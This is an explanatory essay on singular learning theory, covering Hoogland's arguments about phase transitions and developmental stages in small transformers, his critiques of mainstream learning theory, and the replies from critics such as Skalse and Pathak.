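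One chain of SGD transitions ends at a variant of the pentagon in which the unused input has a positive bias. Its λ is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's, but its loss, 0.06180, is higher. On loss and λ alone, the hexagon beats the variant at every sample size, and the variant overtakes the plain pentagon only at about 1,590 samples, long after the hexagon does. SGD had reached a solution that a Bayesian learner with the same 1,000 samples would give little probability.

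Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever SGD moves from one region to another, the posterior ranking of those two regions should swap at some sample size. The swap counts even if a third region holds nearly all the probability, so the move to the pentagon's variant is consistent with the hypothesis. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw, and is inconclusive for those two. But all except one of the observed transitions start from a square, where the loss has no power series. Hoogland dismissed this problem with ReLU networks as unimportant, but it affects most of the evidence here.

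### Stages in small transformers

Larger networks rarely show such plateaus. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024) concedes that the gradient never comes close to zero in language models, although the estimator assumes it is zero. The post calls using λ throughout training "a slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that the network is at a critical point (a place with zero gradient) for part of the data.

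The post is based on experiments that Hoogland and five co-authors ran on a language model (about 3 million parameters) and a regression transformer (about 50,000). In the regression task, each sequence contains examples of a new linear rule, which the network must infer to predict the next output. The researchers smoothed the curve of estimated λ, placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, and then looked for changes inside the networks.

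| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer phrases, use of position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | first part of the induction circuit |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | rest of the induction circuit |
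| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | best guess without using the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | inferring the rule from the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | specializing in typical inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | further specialization |
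| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing significant found |

The induction circuit lets a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". One set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) records which token came before each token. A second set uses these records to find what followed "A" last time. Earlier research had found that the circuit forms during a short "induction bump" in the loss curve. Here, changes in λ divide the bump into two stages, one for each set of heads. The division is only approximate, since the first set starts to attend to previous tokens in stage 2 and is still strengthening in stage 4.

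The post divides stages into two types. In type A, the loss falls and λ rises, as when the network builds a new circuit. In type B, the loss barely moves and λ falls, which the post interprets as compression. Regression stages 3 and 4 are examples of type B. Over these two stages, λ falls by about a third of its earlier rise, many weights in the normalization layers go to zero, and the network gets worse at handling unusually large inputs.

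Language stage 3 is a doubtful example. The loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, nearly twice as fast per step as in stage 4, although Hoogland described it as "changing only slightly". The fall in λ was only about 3% of the preceding rise. The post calls this stage mysterious, and the estimator's sensitivity to its settings is another reason not to rely much on it.

Type B is also hard for the theory to explain. Lowering λ at constant loss lowers the free energy, but if two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ should already have been favored with less data, unless the constant terms outweighed its advantage. More data alone therefore doesn't explain the move. Hoogland and his co-authors call a full account of these stages an open problem.

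The post concluded that the stages validate "a major prediction of SLT". The paper's 2025 journal version is more cautious and leaves the question of causation to future work, which fits the evidence better. Repeated runs gave similar stages, and in the regression task Hessian statistics didn't reveal the stage boundaries, so λ does pick up something real. But the researchers chose what to look for inside the networks, and two of the ten stages had no significant matching change.

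### Large models and dangerous abilities

Hoogland and his co-authors wanted to detect transitions mainly for safety. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* attributes most of the risk to sudden, unwanted changes in a model's values or capabilities. A reader asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive suddenly, when the part of a network that generalizes might grow gradually. Hoogland replied that he and his co-authors don't necessarily expect all dangerous capabilities to arrive suddenly, but that those that do are a natural place to start because they are harder to anticipate and therefore more dangerous. He added that a part of the network can grow steadily while its effect on the whole computation does not.

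The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that *Towards Developmental Interpretability* undersold this argument. Between transitions, change is slow enough for observers to extrapolate, but at a transition they can't. This shows why transitions would matter, but not how many dangerous abilities develop through them. Hoogland and colleagues list four ways their programme could fail: few important structures may form through transitions, transitions may be too frequent to sort through, each may involve most of the network, or understanding the resulting structures may not be enough to understand the whole network.

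Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet answered that the loss lags behind the transition, and that in the toy model λ showed a transition under way earlier than the loss did. He didn't know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

Another reader doubted that the method would work on large models, because some abilities appear only between one model size and the next, such as 10 and 100 billion parameters, and no one has the models in between. Hoogland answered that he was more interested in abilities that emerge during a single training run. Studying those mainly requires storing copies of the network during training, and storage is cheap, though his group would have to train large models itself or work with a lab that does. The same reader proposed the induction bump as a test that would need few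 resources, and the transformer experiments included it.

Later work tested λ further as a measure of complexity. The 2023 post had said that extending the minimum description length principle to singular models was an open problem. This principle favours the model that takes the fewest bits to specify. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), including Hoogland, worked on this problem using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing the weights at lower precision, and found that the estimated λ closely tracks how compressible a model is. This supports λ as a measure of complexity in larger models, but it doesn't test whether these models learn through phase transitions.

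Researchers have also refined the estimate so that it covers one part of a network or one kind of data. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland discussed using this version to find a previously unknown circuit in a language model. This matters for safety because the original λ averages over all the data, and according to the journal paper, only large-scale changes, such as learning from context, are likely to show up as separate stages. A dangerous ability that affects few inputs could easily go unnoticed. Measuring λ on the right data might reveal it, but researchers would have to guess in advance which data to use.

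## What did Hoogland say against mainstream learning theory, and how did readers answer?

Hoogland attacked rival theories while making his case for SLT. He worried that he had focused too narrowly on one theory, so he worked through lecture notes and textbooks on deep learning theory, and found little he thought useful. In February 2023 he opened his sequence by writing that most results in the field "are not actually deep, about learning, or even theories". He wanted to stop other alignment researchers from wasting time on it, and he hoped that provoked experts would tell him where he was wrong.

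Ege Erdil replied that he was still waiting for a theory of deep learning that made predictions in advance, since existing theories mostly explained what experiments had already found. A commenter called interstice thought the earlier posts gave no reason to abandon the field, and that SLT predicted less about real networks than the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats a very wide network as a linear model because each weight barely changes in training. Hoogland agreed that he hadn't presented enough evidence and pointed to the five parts still to come. But he planned to make his case against the NTK in the unpublished post on optimization, so the sequence never fully answered interstice.

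Daniel Paleka doubted that LessWrong readers could judge the mathematics and advised Hoogland to submit a paper to a venue where specialists would scrutinize it. Hoogland said he planned a more technical and diplomatic version.

### What average error leaves out

The standard method in learning theory is empirical risk minimization (ERM), where "risk" means average error. ERM selects the function in a given class with the lowest error on the training data, in the hope that its error on the whole population is also low.

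In his post on empirical risk minimization, Hoogland objected that risk loses information. On a data set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, two classifiers that are each right half the time have the same risk, even if they give opposite answers on every input.

The example is correct, but it comes from a case where learning has failed. Two yes-or-no classifiers disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so if each has an error of 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of inputs. Hoogland acknowledged that near the minimum, functions with similar risk have to be similar. The objection still applies to inputs from a different distribution, where two networks with the same tiny training error can behave very differently.

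He also complained that ERM hides the role of probability. Choosing squared error, for instance, amounts to assuming that the data are a fixed function plus Gaussian noise, but a theorist who starts from the loss never has to mention the noise. He wanted theorists to calculate free energies and derive error bounds from them, rather than aim for the bounds directly.

By April 2025 the learning theorist Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, had defended it. In Pathak's view, ERM is the solution to a mathematical problem called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, not a framework for learning. PAC learning asks for a predictor that will very likely do almost as well as the best one in its class, whatever the data distribution. Modelling the full distribution of inputs and outputs is harder than prediction, and Pathak cited Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general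 problem as a step towards the one of interest. A random outcome doesn't call for a random guess either, since anyone betting on a biased coin should always pick the more likely side. Pathak thought the real weakness of PAC learning was that it requires success on even the worst possible distribution, while neural networks seem to work even where PAC learning is provably impossible.

Hoogland replied that he agreed with all of this. He wrote that the post was outdated and "was trying a little too hard to be provocative", while the one on generalization had held up much better. He was right to back down, because ERM can handle probabilities. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, ERM is the same as maximum likelihood, which is how engineers pretrain language models.

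### The cost of representing a function

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* discusses theorems about what networks can represent. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes. In 1989 Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, provided the layer is wide enough. These theorems ignore the resources an approximation requires, so they give no reason to prefer a network to a polynomial or a lookup table.

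Writing down an arbitrary yes-or-no function of k binary inputs takes 2^k bits, one for each possible input pattern. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10^236 bits, far more than the observable universe could store. The functions people care about must therefore have a great deal of structure.

One kind of structure is a sequence of steps, which deep networks can exploit and shallow ones can't. For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half. Twenty such layers in a row, 40 neurons in all, produce a zigzag of about a million straight segments, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs about a million neurons to produce the same zigzag. Hoogland thought results like this hinted at something real, because many useful tasks break into steps, such as adding a long list of numbers two at a time. But the functions in the proofs are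 contrived, and networks often fail to learn them even when they can represent them.

He concluded that nobody can explain why networks are efficient without assuming something about real-world functions. Seven months later, a critic applied the same standard to SLT.

### Worst-case bounds and random labels

The generalization post makes the best argument in the sequence. Classical theory proves that, with enough samples, training error and population error will be close for every function in a class at once. If the class contains |F| functions, the two errors differ by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

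n ≥ (log 2|F| + log 1/δ) / (2ε²)

A network with a million weights stored at 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings. The formula requires about 1.1 billion samples to keep the gap below five percentage points. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 50,000 for training. When the class is infinite, theorists replace log |F| with another measure of capacity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

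In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that this approach could not work for neural networks. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post from 2026, describes their experiments in detail. The researchers gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained standard networks on them. The networks still reached almost zero training loss, taking only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.2% of its random labels. Weight decay and dropout did little to prevent memorization. A network cannot generalize from random labels, so any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training method has to allow for a total failure to generalize, even when the labels are real.

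Theorists turned to studying individual trained networks, asking, for instance, how much noise the weights can tolerate. According to Hoogland, the best of the resulting bounds for handwritten digits were still about ten times the actual test error. Flatness was also an unreliable guide to generalization, because networks trained on random labels routinely end up in flatter minima than networks trained on correct labels.

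SLT compares regions of parameter space, a level between the whole class and the single network. For an idealized Bayesian learner with plenty of data, λ/n is the expected excess error itself, while other theories give an upper limit. If the learner instead draws one network from the posterior, which is closer to what engineers do, the excess is (λ + ν)/n. Here ν is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the posterior's networks differ in the probabilities they assign to the data. In a classical model ν equals λ, so a single draw has twice the excess error of the Bayesian learner's averaged prediction. Hoogland admitted that little is known about ν in real networks.

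However, a PAC bound holds at a stated number of samples for any data distribution, while λ/n is a large-n approximation, and λ depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Pathak objected to this dependence in an exchange collected in *All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*, arguing that a theory should predict generalization without knowing the true distribution, because anyone with extra samples can check a test set. Hoogland called the dependence on data one of SLT's great strengths. The random-label experiments support him, since the same network generalizes on one set of labels and not on another. But he granted that a test set is more or less enough for data from the same distribution.

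Pathak also pointed out that VC dimension measures what a model class can do, not how many parameters it has, so redundant parameters don't inflate it. Hoogland conceded that his complaint about miscounted parameters was a criticism of the BIC. He said he wanted to understand how networks behave when the data distribution changes. Pathak asked for theorems. Hoogland answered that SLT gives "an essentially complete account" of the Bayesian case when the distribution stays the same, and that his group had published nothing yet on the case where it changes. Another reply mentioned two papers by Watanabe on changed distributions. They prove an upper bound, the kind of result Hoogland had disparaged in the sequence, and show that terms one can usually ignore become important.

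Bounds have also improved. Some newer ones depend on the description length of each individual function rather than on the whole class, and they give non-trivial guarantees even for large language models. If the million-weight network above can be compressed to 8,000 bits, the number of samples needed falls from 1.1 billion to 1.1 million. Hoogland was right about the capacity of whole classes, but he dismissed bounds in general too quickly.

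### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse made the most searching criticism of SLT itself in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse 2023), published on 19 November 2023. Skalse had worked on generalization in neural networks and wanted to know why they find functions that do well on new data when they could express far more functions that fit the training data equally well but do badly on new data. Skalse accepted SLT's theorem that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, but not the inference that a low λ means a simple function. λ depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and one can choose a map that gives complicated functions a lower λ than simple ones.

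The example in *My criticism of singular learning theory* is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the only data point, y = 1 at x = 1. Most people would guess the constant, but Skalse argued that this learner is biased toward x⁴, because more parameters can vary freely around that solution, which gives it the lowest λ.

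The preference is real, but λ doesn't explain it. Drawing every parameter evenly between −1 and 1 gives the coefficient of x⁴ an average size of 1/2 and the constant term, a product of five parameters, an average size of 1/32. The x⁴ term therefore tends to be larger before the learner is given any data. But λ is 5/2 whichever of the five functions is the truth. Only the multiplicity m differs, falling from 11 for x⁴ to 7 for the constant.

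A smaller model makes Skalse's point with λ itself:

f(x) = a·x⁴ + b³

The function x⁴ has a lower λ than the constant 1, although it is more complicated. If the true function is x⁴, the excess loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, b has to be 1, where the cube isn't flat, so λ = 1.

A neuron that outputs a·tanh(b·t) does the opposite. The zero function has λ = 1/2, as in the network that outputs a·b·t. Any other function the neuron can express determines both weights up to a joint change of sign, and has λ = 1. One commenter made the same argument for wider networks. If a network with three neurons generated the data and the model has four, the spare neuron leaves extra freedom in the weights, which lowers λ. Skalse answered that this helps only if small networks describe the world well.

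Hoogland called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space (one can always double θ₂ and halve θ₃). His favourite example of a symmetry that exists only at particular weights was a ReLU network whose output is a line with several bends. When two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears from the function, and its position can shift as far as the next bend without changing the output. Simpler functions have more of these hidden bends, so their weights can vary more freely.

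Skalse admitted that the example was cherry-picked and agreed that in neural networks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity. But that link is specific to neural networks and doesn't follow from the theorems. Hoogland agreed that one needs to understand the map from parameters to functions, though he suspected that most of its details wouldn't matter. He compared λ to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which also depends on an arbitrary choice (of programming language) but only up to a constant. His "wild conjecture" was that a similar correspondence holds between model classes. Such a correspondence can't preserve the ranking of functions in general. Moving the cube in the small model, to get a³x⁴ + b, gives the constant function the lower λ, and neither version has symmetries that could explain the difference.

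Hoogland's co-author Daniel Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. In his view, it did not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, although it reduced that problem to asking why their λ is low on such data. Skalse said this gap was exactly the criticism. Murfet also accepted that the posts had misled people, because he had met some at a workshop in Berkeley who believed SLT had settled the matter.

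Skalse's own explanation doesn't single out neural networks either. Skalse argued that simple functions take up much more of a network's parameter space, and that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. A commenter objected that complicated functions get little volume under any simple map from parameters to functions, including the one used in polynomial fits, which can generalize very poorly.

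They also disagreed about the limit of infinite data. Skalse thought it uninteresting because classical theory already proves that any class with a finite VC dimension generalizes in that limit. Murfet considered the limit's usefulness an empirical question and cited the polygon experiments, where the free energy formula worked with fairly few samples. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula also requires the singularity to remain exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, which is a strong assumption for real data.

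### SLT and its rivals by 2026

In his generalization post, published eleven days after Skalse's criticism, Hoogland was careful on this point. He wrote that the trade-off between accuracy and complexity explains why networks are able to generalize, but not why their low-loss solutions should include any with a low λ. He was less careful afterwards, telling Pathak that simple solutions occupy more volume, are easier to find and generalize better, which skips the step Skalse had questioned. The summary of his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still credits SLT with explaining why neural networks generalize.

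The best evidence for the missing step is the finding by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues that the estimated λ tracks how far one can compress the Pythia language models. It shows that a low λ is associated with a short description of the weights, but not whether it is also associated with a short program for the function. Some researchers suspect that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that uses every possible program but gives shorter ones more weight. A proof of this would largely answer Skalse, but in 2026 the idea was still an informal hypothesis.

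Erdil's request for predictions has had only a partial answer. The alignment researcher Alex Turner said that anyone who could predict which functions fill most of a network's parameter space could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalization. Hoogland replied that SLT already makes such predictions and pointed to a post by Murfet. Turner noted that the post didn't seem to address deep learning directly. Hoogland said that the post's results held for one particular setting and that he expected SLT to make meaningful predictions about deep learning in the future.

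In the discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, its author argued that a new theory should offer either a clear insight that the old one lacked or convincing experimental results. The author thought SLT had such insights, including that the old theory did not account for degeneracy in the loss landscape, but admitted not having kept up with the work. Within days the author had also become slightly more positive about academic theory, mainly because of mean-field theory, which describes a wide network by the distribution of its neurons. A commenter had reported that the NTK can reproduce how networks generalize on handwritten digits but not the algorithm they learn for modular addition. Mean-field theory does reproduce that algorithm, at least for Bayesian learners. This partly justifies Hoogland's low opinion of the NTK, but the field he had told alignment researchers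 to avoid had produced a serious competitor to SLT.
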